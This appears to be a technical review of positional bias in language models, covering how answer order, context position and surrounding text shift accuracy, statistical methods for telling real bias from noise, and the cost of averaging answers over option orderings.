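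These gaps are small beside the drop of more than 20 points that the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* study found for GPT-3.5. But Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random from the dataset, so most were probably easy to rule out, whereas real search results tend to be about the same subject as the question. And with 500 questions, a two-point gap is a difference of only ten answers, which could be chance.

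GPT-5.2's gap was 2.7 points with Chinese documents and 20.8 points on Chinese multiple-choice questions, so Chinese does not make this model sensitive to position in every task.

Li and colleagues scored individual questions from 0 to 5 by counting at how many of the five positions the model answered correctly. They used these scores to find 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to resolve a conflict between documents, and in 27.7% it had overlooked the most relevant document. They did not report how often the answer to a single question depended on position, or whether the best position differed between questions.

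### Short and full context windows

A model's context window is the longest text it can take in at once. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether positional bias depends on how much of the window the prompt fills. The study used six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and four sets of 100 short problems. In one problem, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states directly. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two facts.

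The researchers put the problem at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the length of the whole from 6% to 100% of the window. They defined three measures:

- Primacy: accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle.
- Recency: accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle.
- Lost in the middle: primacy plus recency if both are positive, and otherwise zero.

When the prompt filled up to about half the context window, models did worst with the problem in the middle. In longer prompts, accuracy at the start fell to or below the level of the middle, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the problem was at the end, worse in the middle and worst at the start. Veseli and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Studies with prompts of a few thousand tokens found lower accuracy in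 the middle, while one with about 100,000 tokens did not.

Their third measure can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% at the start, 65% in the middle and 85% at the end. The lost-in-the-middle score is zero because the middle is not the worst position, but moving the text still changes accuracy by up to 25 points.

In a short prompt, the same problem is easier for a model at the start than in the middle, but in a long prompt it can be harder at the start. One fixed set of weights for "start", "middle" and "end" could not correct the bias at both lengths. The results are averages over problems, so they show that the typical bias changes with prompt length, but not whether it varies between prompts of equal length.

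Position mainly affected whether a model found the relevant text. When a model got the retrieval question right, it answered 72% to 82% of the matching reasoning questions correctly, and position made much less difference. When it got the retrieval question wrong, it answered 35% to 52% correctly, about what guessing would give on these true-or-false questions.

Tests like these are expensive even with only three positions. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo at about $10,000.

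### The model or the language?

*Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models in five languages, with 2,000 questions per language. The one relevant passage came first, in the middle or last. The table shows accuracy in percent when the prompt gave no hint about which passage was relevant.

| Language | Llama3-8B: first | Middle | Last | Qwen2.5-7B: first | Middle | Last |
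|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Russian | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| German | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Hindi | 72.9 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Vietnamese | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 |

Llama3-8B did best with the passage first and worst with it last in all five languages. Qwen2.5-7B did best with the passage last in English, German and Hindi, in the middle in Russian, and first in Vietnamese, but its differences between positions were small and some may be due to chance. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that positional bias depends mostly on the model, with smaller effects of language, which fits the direction of Llama3-8B's bias.

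The size of the bias is harder to interpret. The gap between first and last place was 2.1 points in English and 4.0 in Russian, but 7.3 in German, 8.5 in Hindi and 8.1 in Vietnamese. The German, Hindi and Vietnamese questions came from the same collection, while the English and Russian questions came from two others and were much easier for the models. The variation could therefore be due to the question collections just as easily as to the languages.

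An instruction had a larger effect. In another version, Menschikov and colleagues gave each passage a relevance score and instructed the model to reply that it had no answer if no score was high enough. When they set every score to zero, including the right passage's, Llama3-8B's accuracy in Hindi fell to 30.9% with the right passage first and 3.8% with it last, a difference of 27.1 points instead of 8.5. In English, the difference rose from 2.1 points to 10.3. The false scores reduced accuracy more when the right passage was in the position where this model was already least accurate.

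### What surrounds the question

Whether a question's position matters can depend on the text around it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. The filler was solved maths problems, the same kind of problems without solutions, or unrelated news and encyclopedia articles. They tested nine models from five Chinese developers, with 50 problems in each condition. The table shows how many points accuracy changed at 64,000 tokens when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

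| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not tested |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not tested |

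MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems when they came at the end of a set of solved problems, but only 8% when they came in the middle. Position hardly mattered when the surrounding text was unrelated. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost no accuracy in the middle of solved problems at any length, but lost 14 to 22 points in the middle of unsolved ones. The loss at the greatest length is uncertain, because accuracy in the middle was 76% with one random selection and 90% with another.

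The models often answered the wrong problem. Among the five older models (the first five in the table), 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. For Qwen 2.5-7B at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer among solved problems matched the answer to the last problem in the prompt. Adding a copy of the target problem at the end, while keeping the original in the middle, returned accuracy at 8,000 tokens to within 4 points of its usual level for a problem at the end in all nine models.

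So the models could solve the problems, but the test partly measured whether they could tell which problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the failure better than sensitivity to position. A document assistant might have the same difficulty finding one clause among many similar ones, but might not when searching unrelated articles.

These results also suggest that thinking doesn't make models immune. All four newer models lost accuracy among unsolved problems at every length, including the three with thinking on. Of those three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 16 to 32 points, Kimi-K2.6 lost 20 to 38, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 44 to 56. GLM-5.1, which had thinking off, lost 36 to 50 points, less than MiMo-V2.5-Pro at every length.

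## When is a measured bias real?

A prompt can look biased because the model's answers are partly random, and a real bias can go unnoticed because the questions are too easy. A preference for the letter A can be mistaken for a preference for the first option. Among hundreds of prompts, a few will look biased by chance. These errors matter a great deal when testing whether bias depends on the prompt, because chance alone makes the measured bias vary between prompts.

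### How much bias chance produces

With black-box access, a researcher estimates a prompt's positional distribution by counting sampled answers. Suppose the model has no positional bias, and the researcher draws N answers, each to a random ordering of K options. Every position should get a share of 1/K, but the observed shares will vary. If s(k) is the observed share of position k, its relative deviation from uniform is K × s(k) − 1, and the square of this averages

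(K − 1) / N.

With four options and 24 answers, the expected squared relative deviation for an unbiased prompt is 3/24, or 0.125. The typical relative deviation is the square root of that, about 35%, so a position that should get 6 of the 24 answers will often get 4 or 8. The biased prompt in an earlier section, with averages of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, has a squared relative deviation of 0.12, so the noise is as large as the bias it might hide. On the total variation scale, an unbiased prompt gets an average measured bias of 0.14 from 24 answers, close to the true bias of 0.15 in that example.

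Random variation can also look like a bias that changes direction between prompts. With two options and 24 answers per prompt, a model with no positional bias will choose one position at least 16 times on about 15 of every 100 prompts. It will choose the first position more often on roughly half of those prompts and the second on the rest.

Collecting ten times as many answers reduces the 0.125 to 0.0125. A researcher can also subtract the noise. If D is the squared relative deviation averaged over the K positions, and N is the number of answers, then (N × D − (K − 1)) / (N − 1) gives the correct value on average. The result may be negative for a single prompt, so the correction is mainly useful for averages over many prompts.

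The formula is an upper limit if the researcher uses each of the 24 orderings exactly once. A model that always chooses the same option would then pick each position exactly six times, with no noise.

### Repeats and baselines

The simplest way to measure noise is to send the same prompt again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judge models compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, and for 28% of the pairs the figure was above 20%. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

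Setting the temperature to 0 reduced this inconsistency but did not eliminate it, possibly because of how providers' servers group requests and round numbers. This weakens Wang and colleagues' assumption that every change at temperature 0 comes from rearranging the prompt. They repeated prompts only at temperature 0.7, where four models' changes did not clearly exceed the noise. Those four models also generated the most hidden text before answering, 156 to 512 tokens per reply. Wang and colleagues suggest that this text may add randomness but don't claim to have shown it.

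Repeating a prompt measures only noise, and a model can be both very consistent and very biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the judge Qwen 3 8B chose the same position on each repeat. It had the highest test–retest score in the study, 0.992, and also one of the largest position biases.

A split-half check helps separate real positional bias from chance. The researcher collects at least two answers to every ordering, divides them into two halves, and estimates the positional distribution from each half. If the model chooses the third position more often in one half only by chance, it has no tendency to do so in the other.

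A researcher also needs to know what an unbiased model would score. For example, a judge that picks one of two texts at random gives the same verdict in both orders half the time. *mimeo* (2026) points out that this rate changes if the judge can call a tie. A judge that randomly calls a tie 80% of the time and picks each text 10% of the time agrees with itself on 66% of pairs (0.8² + 2 × 0.1²). The safest baseline is a simulation with no positional bias but the same number of runs, orderings and rate of ties as the real experiment.

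*Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two baselines for how often a judge's verdict changes when the two texts are swapped. In the first, the judge prefers one text and picks it with probability p each time, so its verdict changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In the second, the judge ignores the texts and picks whichever comes first with probability q, so its verdict changes with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A rate above 50% therefore requires some effect of position. A Gemma judge's rate was above 50%, and the second baseline implies that it picked the first text about 88% of the time. The Llama and Qwen judges had rates below 50%, which either random errors or a mild bias could produce.

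Finally, one statistical model can use all the prompts at once. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for comparisons between chatbots, estimating position bias together with the judge's preferences for long answers and for models from its own developer. The position estimate of −0.165 means that the judge, GPT-4, favoured the second response. A single estimate can't show how the bias varies between prompts, but the same approach can estimate a bias for each prompt and pull the noisiest estimates towards the average. The remaining variation is an estimate of how much the prompts really differ.

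### One wording is not the prompt

A researcher with white-box access can compute the exact positional distribution without sampling noise, but only for the prompt wording tested. The distribution might change if "Choose the best answer" became "Which answer is best?", so a difference in measured bias between two prompts might come from their phrasing.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how misleading results can be without such a check. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the model was about as sensitive to harmless rewording as to gender. They then revisited an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when chance alone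 would produce about 6 at the usual 5% threshold.

The same comparison would help with positional bias. A researcher can paraphrase the question while leaving the options in place, and check whether reordering the options changes the probabilities more than the paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues match the number of altered tokens in the two conditions, but reordering can't be matched perfectly because it moves many tokens without changing any word. They also recommend comparing probabilities rather than counting changed answers, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real effect even if the answer stays the same.

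Probabilities from a commercial service may not be exactly repeatable. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), scores from models on shared servers differed between runs by a median of only 0.007. But rankings based on those scores had a median correlation of 0.40 between runs, because the differences between items were much smaller than the noise. A list of the "most biased" prompts could be just as unstable, even if each measurement is nearly right.

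### When questions are too easy

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on MMLU questions from five subjects, using every ordering of the answer options. The 24,000 runs work out to 50 questions per subject for each model. Tamba could detect positional bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

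The study used a chi-squared test, which compares counts with what an unbiased model would be expected to produce. If f(k) is the number of times the model picked position k, and E is the number expected for each position, then

χ² = Σ (f(k) − E)² / E, summed over the K positions.

With four positions, random picks give a χ² of 3 on average and above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat a value above 7.8 as significant. But χ² grows with the number of runs, even if each position's share of the picks stays the same. Cramér's V removes this effect. For a single row of counts, it is the square root of χ² / (N × (K − 1)), where N is the number of runs and K is the number of positions. It is 0 when the model picks every position equally often and 1 when it always picks the same one.

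Tamba added bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result depends on the particular questions used. To compute one, a researcher randomly draws a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Cramér's V can't be negative, so an interval above zero is not by itself evidence of bias.

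High accuracy can hide bias. Suppose a model gets 1,176 of 1,200 runs right (98%), with the right answer at each of the four positions in 300 runs. If all 24 errors are picks of A, the strongest preference those errors could show, the model picks A 324 times and each other position 292 times. The resulting χ² is 2.56, well below the 7.8 needed for significance. Even with every error at A, the result is significant only with at least 42 errors, or an accuracy of 96.5% or less. That is close to Tamba's upper limit of 95%, if the test counts all answers by position.

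Tamba therefore describes finding no signal when a model scores above the band as "not measurable, not unbiased". Every frontier model scores above the band on standard MMLU, so finding no bias there is weak evidence of how the model would behave on harder questions.

These limits are not universal. They come from at most 20 combinations of model and subject, and the upper one depends on the number of runs. With about 56,000 runs per model and prompt version, as Li and colleagues had, errors that all fell on A would be detectable at accuracies up to about 99.5%. The lower limit also has exceptions. In Zong and colleagues' study, Falcon-7B had an obvious preference for A even though its accuracy on MMLU was far below 60%. Tamba explains the lower limit by suggesting that a general difficulty with processing the options masks differences between subjects, which is a narrower claim than that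 bias can't be detected at all.

One way to deal with the ceiling is to use harder questions. Another is to test only the errors, since the right answers are spread evenly by design and so give no information about position. In the example above, 24 errors out of 24 at A would be striking, provided they came from many questions rather than two questions run repeatedly. With white-box access, averaging logarithms can reveal a preference too weak to change a confident answer.

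*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) shows how to check whether a ceiling explains an effect. Judges gave lower scores after seeing an earlier score, possibly only because their original scores were near the top of the scale. The study compared the size of the drop with the distance from the top, then repeated the analysis without the highest scores and still found an average drop of 0.23 points. A similar check for positional bias would compare prompts on which the model is about equally confident.

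To claim that a bias is absent or trivial, a researcher needs an equivalence test. This means first choosing the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then testing whether the true effect is within that limit in both directions. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) ran this test on Gemma 4 under ten conditions, with a limit of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale (about 16%). In eight of the ten, the whole confidence interval was beyond the limit, so the order effect was too large to be trivial.

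### Position or label?

Running all K! orderings doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter if the letter A always comes first. To separate them, a researcher has to vary letter and position independently. With two options there are four combinations, shown here with invented probabilities.

| Text in first place | Letter in first place | First position's probability |
|---|---|---|
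| a | A | 0.80 |
| a | B | 0.50 |
| b | A | 0.60 |
| b | B | 0.30 |

The first option averages 0.55, so first place adds 0.05 to the 0.50 expected without bias. It averages 0.70 when its letter is A and 0.40 when its letter is B. Half the difference, 0.15, is the effect of the letter. The same calculation gives 0.10 for the effect of the text. An ordinary test uses only the two rows with A in first place, which average 0.70. It would show a positional bias of 0.20, of which 0.15 comes from the letter.

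Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this method to 20 moral dilemmas, using ten frontier models and 1.35 million runs. In a yes/no question, a bias toward or against "yes" could come from the word itself, its usual position as the first option, or the verdict it expresses, such as approval. Researchers often check for bias by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", but a mismatch between the answers doesn't show which of these factors caused it. Huang varied the direction of the question, the printed order and the answer labels in every combination.

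The largest apparent preferences for yes or no came almost entirely from the word and its position. In several of the newest models, the usual check found almost nothing, but the full set of combinations revealed a bias of up to 0.42 toward the verdict itself, which changing only the order and labels could not have exposed. Asking the models to reason changed the mix of biases without removing them. A very decisive model can look robust merely because its answers are too extreme to move, so Huang also fitted separate numbers for how easily the framing moves a model and how decisive the model is.

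Another design keeps each option's label attached to its text when the order changes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses this design to present each question in eight orders to models that include GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A changed answer can't come from a new label, but the design can't distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for its text. Six of the eight orders are random, so each option may not appear in each position equally often.

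Changing the type of label is a weaker check. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures how often a judge agrees with itself when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. A judge that always picks the first label, whether A or 1, would agree with itself every time.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the content at all. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models only the answer options from legal questions, with the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignored the content would be right at each position as often as it picked that position, so its four accuracies would add up to 1. One model's accuracies added up to 1.427, which means it was using clues in the options as well as position. Nova Pro's added up to 1.085, and its average accuracy was not clearly better than chance.

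### Testing many prompts

At the 5% threshold, 100 tests of unbiased prompts will produce about five false positives. The Holm correction guards against this. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) applies this correction to 32 chi-squared tests of answer position.

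A software guide, pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, shows why both the correction and the choice of test matter. It tested 15 model settings on all 190 pairs of 20 writing samples, in both orders and with several prompt templates. With the first template, 6 of the 15 settings had a p-value below 0.05, but the guide doesn't correct for the number of tests. With a Holm correction, only 3 remain significant.

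But its test is poorly suited to pairs shown in both orders, because it treats all 380 verdicts as independent coin flips. A pair that keeps the same winner always produces one pick of the first position and one of the second, so only the pairs whose winner changes can reveal a bias. We can calculate how those pairs split between the two positions from the published shares.

| Model | Pairs that changed | First both times | Second both times | Published p | p from changed pairs |
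|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 1 | 33 | 0.001 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 0 | 31 | 0.002 | < 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 0.003 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.1, thinking | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0.006 | < 0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0.027 | < 0.0001 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21 | 2 | 19 | 0.090 | 0.0002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.878 | 0.82 |

On this test, seven of the 15 settings remain significant after a Holm correction, although the p-values are somewhat too small because each writing sample appears in 19 pairs. In the table, GPT-4o favoured the second text on every pair that changed, which fits a single fixed preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split 11 to 9 on the pairs that changed. It may have broken ties at random, or it may have had real preferences in opposite directions on different pairs. Repeated runs would be needed to distinguish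 these explanations.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found significant bias on 24 of 29 questions, which false positives can't explain because chance would produce only about one. A more serious problem is that "A" is ambiguous. The paper defines it as the response shown first, and also says that the order was random in each run. If A means the first position, the judges chose the same position in about 95% of runs on a typical question, regardless of which response was there. If A means one particular response, the judges consistently preferred that response and showed hardly any positional bias.

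Different orderings of the same prompt are not independent observations. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) tested 400 questions in three rotations each and first calculated its intervals as if it had 1,200 separate prompts. It then repeated the main comparisons with a bootstrap that kept the three rotations of each question together. Every result kept the same direction, but keeping the rotations together is the right default.

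### A test for variation between prompts

Showing that bias varies doesn't require a separate test for every prompt. One test of the whole set is enough:

1. Choose the prompts in advance, including many that the model finds hard. Run each in the same balanced set of orderings, with letters and positions changed independently, and collect at least two answers per ordering.
2. Split the answers to each ordering into two halves. In each half, calculate every prompt's positional distribution and subtract the average distribution of all the prompts.
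3. For each prompt, multiply the two halves' results position by position and add up the products. Then average over the prompts. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so this average will be near zero if all the prompts have the same positional distribution.
4. Simulate a model with one fixed preference. Give it the same position weights on every prompt but a separate belief about each prompt's options, both estimated from the real answers. Put its simulated answers through steps 2 and 3, and repeat this thousands of times.
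5. Compare the real result with the simulated ones. The p-value is (1 + the number of simulations with a result at least as large) / (1 + the number of simulations), the formula that *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses for its shuffled data.
6. Reword the prompts and repeat the test, using the original wording as one half and the new wording as the other. If the result holds, the bias does not depend on one exact phrasing.

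Step 4 is necessary because even a fixed preference affects close questions more than easy ones. Without noise, step 3 gives 0.005 for the tie and the easy question in the first section's example of a fixed preference, and 0.18 for that section's two invented questions with opposite biases.

With white-box access, the researcher can skip the split and use the average of logarithms, which should be the same for every prompt if the preference is fixed. To count as a positive result, this average must differ more between prompts than between rewordings of the same prompt. In either version of the test, a positive result rules out one fixed preference that multiplies the probabilities. It doesn't show whether each prompt has its own preferred position or the model is reacting to which options are next to each other.

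## What does full averaging cost, and when is it worth it?

Running a prompt in every ordering takes 2 runs with two options, 24 with four and 3,628,800 with ten. For pairs, this is practical on every prompt. For longer lists, full averaging is mainly useful on a sample of prompts, to test whether a correction that needs fewer runs would work on the rest.

### The number of runs

| Options | Orderings per question | Rotations per question | Runs for 1,000 questions, all orderings | Runs for 1,000 questions, rotations |
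|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 120,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 3.6 billion | 10,000 |

Researchers limit how often they run every ordering, even at the low end of this table. Zheng and colleagues ran all 24 orderings of four-option questions but skipped the full set on a five-option benchmark because of the cost. Ok and colleagues ran every ordering for only 8 of their 41 models, on 4 of their 12 benchmarks.

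The number of output tokens per run also varies. If a researcher can read the label probabilities, each run needs only one. A model that reasons before answering may write thousands, and 24 orderings require 24 separate chains of reasoning. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found that shuffling the options changed few of the frontier models' answers, so averaging may use the most tokens on the models that benefit least.

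### Why a correction for one prompt saves no runs

Per-prompt prior matching requires running a prompt in all 24 orderings of its answers, so Liusie and colleagues call it useful only as analysis. Anyone who has run them all can average each answer's probability directly. This removes all sensitivity to order, while the per-prompt weights remove only the part that comes from a preference for certain positions. The weights also don't help with the next question, because they describe the bias of a single prompt.

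Direct averaging was also usually more accurate than per-prompt prior matching. In the paper's main results, it did better in 26 of the 28 model-task combinations, tied in one and lost by 0.2 points in the other. A researcher can use the weights to explain why the model gave a wrong answer in one ordering, but already has the averaged answer by the time the weights are available.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proves that averaging a model's probabilities over orderings never gives a worse log loss than the orderings give on average. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 0.9 in one ordering and 0.1 in another, the log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. Accuracy can still fall, as it did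 when Llama2-7B answered MMLU questions by majority vote.

There is a possible exception to the claim that per-prompt weights save no runs. If the bias on a prompt only multiplies the probability of each position, two runs are enough to remove it for any number of options. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three options:

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
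| Ordering abc | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Ordering bca | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Second row divided by first | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.29 |

Dividing the rows cancels each position's weight and leaves the model's belief in b relative to a, c relative to b, and a relative to c, each multiplied by the same unknown constant. The three true ratios must multiply to 1, but the numbers in the last row multiply to 0.67. Dividing each number by the cube root of 0.67 removes the constant and gives 2, 1.5 and 0.33. The model's beliefs in a, b and c are therefore in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3, so its real preference is c, although it chose b in the second run.

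There seems to be no published test of this shortcut. It would fail if the model also reacted to which options are next to each other, and two runs don't provide enough data to detect that failure. Averaging over all orderings doesn't require assuming that such effects are absent.

### Auditing items and finding doubtful answers

Benchmark developers can run every ordering once, before publication, to find questions whose answers depend on order. If several models switch between the same two options, both options may be defensible and the question may need rewriting. If only one model does, the problem is more likely to be in that model. With five models, the audit takes 120 runs per four-option question, and users of the benchmark don't have to repeat it.

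A user who needs reliable individual answers can reserve the extra runs for questions whose answers are most likely to change. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mostly on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities in the original ordering. When they compared a question whose answer changed with one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time in the median case. One run per question is therefore a reasonable guide to which questions need more. With 1,000 four-option questions, running all 24 orderings only for the 200 with the smallest gaps reduces the total from 24,000 runs to 5,600. This method will miss some unstable answers, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

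The extra runs are of little use when a model is already very accurate. If its answer to a question changes between rotations, at least one of those answers must be wrong, so the share of questions whose answers change can't exceed K × (1 − A), where A is accuracy averaged over the K rotations. A model that is 99% accurate on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 4% of them. Running each question once, in a randomly chosen rotation, is enough to estimate A. The limit applies only to rotations, and other orderings may change more answers.

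One ordering may be enough to estimate a model's average score on a whole benchmark. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) reports that, on its continuous metrics, reordering raised the scores of some questions and lowered others by a similar amount, so the overall average stayed about the same across orderings. But when Ok and colleagues changed the rotation, 15.4% of model pairs swapped ranks on a benchmark. Averaging over orderings is therefore more useful for comparing two models with close scores than for getting an approximate score for one.

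### Rotations and other balanced sets

Rotations balance positions but not neighbours. In the four rotations of abcd, b comes directly after a three times and never directly after c or d. Only four of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours occur.

A different set of four orderings balances both:

- abdc
- bcad
- cdba
- dacb

Each option is in each position once, and each of the 12 pairs of neighbours occurs once. Designs like this are common in experiments where people try several treatments in sequence. This one needs no more orderings than the rotations, but it does not balance, for example, which options are two places apart. The choice of set may matter little in practice, since Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of orderings that put every option in every position once worked about as well as the rotations.

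In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of a majority vote over the four rotations with that of a majority vote over all 24 orderings. They tested six models that accept audio, including Gemini-2.0-Flash, on two sets of four-option questions about sounds and on spoken versions of the same questions. The table shows accuracy in percent on the original version of MMAU, one of the two sets.

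| Model | One ordering | Rotations | All orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 65.3 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 70.8 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 74.2 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 55.0 | 59.8 | 63.4 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 64.6 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

Across the 24 combinations of model and question set, rotations raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, and the full set added another 1.5. The three extra runs for rotations therefore gave about 65% of the total gain, or 0.9 points per run, while the next 20 runs added 0.07 points each. The full set was more accurate than rotations in 22 of the 24 combinations. Part of its advantage may come from voting rather than better balance, because four votes often tie and 24 votes do so less often.

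The same study reports bias scores for the voted answers, and these can be misleading. For Gemini-2.0-Flash on MMAU, one score rose from 0.024 with a single ordering to 0.037 with all 24. That score compares accuracy between groups of questions, sorted by the letter of the right answer. But a vote over every ordering can't depend on where the dataset put the right answer, except perhaps in how it breaks ties, so the 0.037 must mostly reflect differences in difficulty between the groups.

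Ok and colleagues combined an ordering with its reverse, which takes even fewer runs. With four options, an answer at A in one run is at D in the other, and an answer at B moves to C. A steady preference for earlier options cancels, because every answer gets one early and one late position. But a preference for the two outer positions over the two inner ones remains, because an answer that starts on the outside stays there. On average, about half of the models' preference for certain letters, measured by its standard deviation, was of the kind that survives reversal.

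### Random orderings

A researcher can also average over k orderings drawn at random. If an answer's probability has a standard deviation of s over all its orderings, the standard deviation of the average is

s / √k.

Suppose the spread s is 0.2. Averaging over 4 random orderings reduces it to 0.10, 25 to 0.04, and 100 to 0.02. The number of possible orderings does not appear in the formula, so a ten-option question needs no more random orderings than a four-option question with the same spread. Averaging over all 3,628,800 orderings of ten options is impossible in practice, but 100 random ones give nearly the same answer unless the top two options are very close.

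Tests by Chlon and colleagues show this kind of diminishing return, although they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt rather than the answer options. On multiple-choice questions made from school maths problems, the log loss was 1.542 with one ordering, 1.516 with two, 1.502 with four and 1.495 with eight. Each doubling lowered the loss by about half as much as the one before (0.026, then 0.014, then 0.007). We would expect this from the formula, because the loss from a small spread is roughly proportional to the square of the spread, which falls as 1/k. If the pattern continued, eight orderings would give almost 90% of the possible improvement.

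Accuracy stayed near 43% throughout. In a second test, on 1,200 MMLU questions, averaging over 16 random orders of the examples raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model still got 359 questions wrong. It had answered 319 of those wrong in every order tried, so averaging could not have helped with them.

With only a few runs, rotations balance positions more reliably than random orderings. Four random orderings put a particular answer in all four positions only about 9% of the time, and otherwise some positional bias remains by chance. A researcher can combine the two methods by drawing one random ordering for each question and running its four rotations. This balances positions within every question and varies the neighbours from one question to the next.

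### Reusing computation

The orderings of a prompt share most of their text. A language model processes text from left to right and stores intermediate results for each token in the key–value (KV) cache. If the passage and question come before the options, their stored results are the same in every ordering. Guda and colleagues' method, BaQCKV, therefore computes these results once and processes only the options again for each ordering.

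If the passage and question have Q tokens, the options have O tokens and there are k orderings, the share of tokens saved is

(k − 1) × Q / (k × (Q + O)).

With a passage and question of 300 tokens, options of 60 tokens and 24 orderings, the model normally processes 8,640 tokens. The cache reduces this to 1,740, a saving of 80%. For a 40-token question with 40 tokens of options, the saving is only 48%. The largest saving in the paper is 54.4%.

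Caching loses no accuracy in principle, since it produces the same average as running every ordering from the start. But the options still go through the model K! times, so averaging over ten options remains impractical. Caching also requires control over how the model runs, and it saves less computation if the model writes out its reasoning, because that text differs between orderings.

Guda and colleagues also use their permutation bias metric, the variance of each answer's probability over all orderings, to train a model to be less biased. They adjust only a small set of added weights. Because a model could reach zero variance by giving every option the same probability, they also penalize uncertain answers. Training reduced the metric by 58% on average, so much of the bias remains, but each question then needs only one run. The method requires access to the model's weights.

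### Small models trained on averaged answers

Liusie and colleagues proposed doing the averaging for training instead of during use. They averaged a large model's answers over orderings, then trained a much smaller model, the student, to reproduce the averages from a single ordering. The students had 110 or 330 million parameters, while the large models had 7 or 11 billion. Training needs no answer key because the student learns from the large model's averages.

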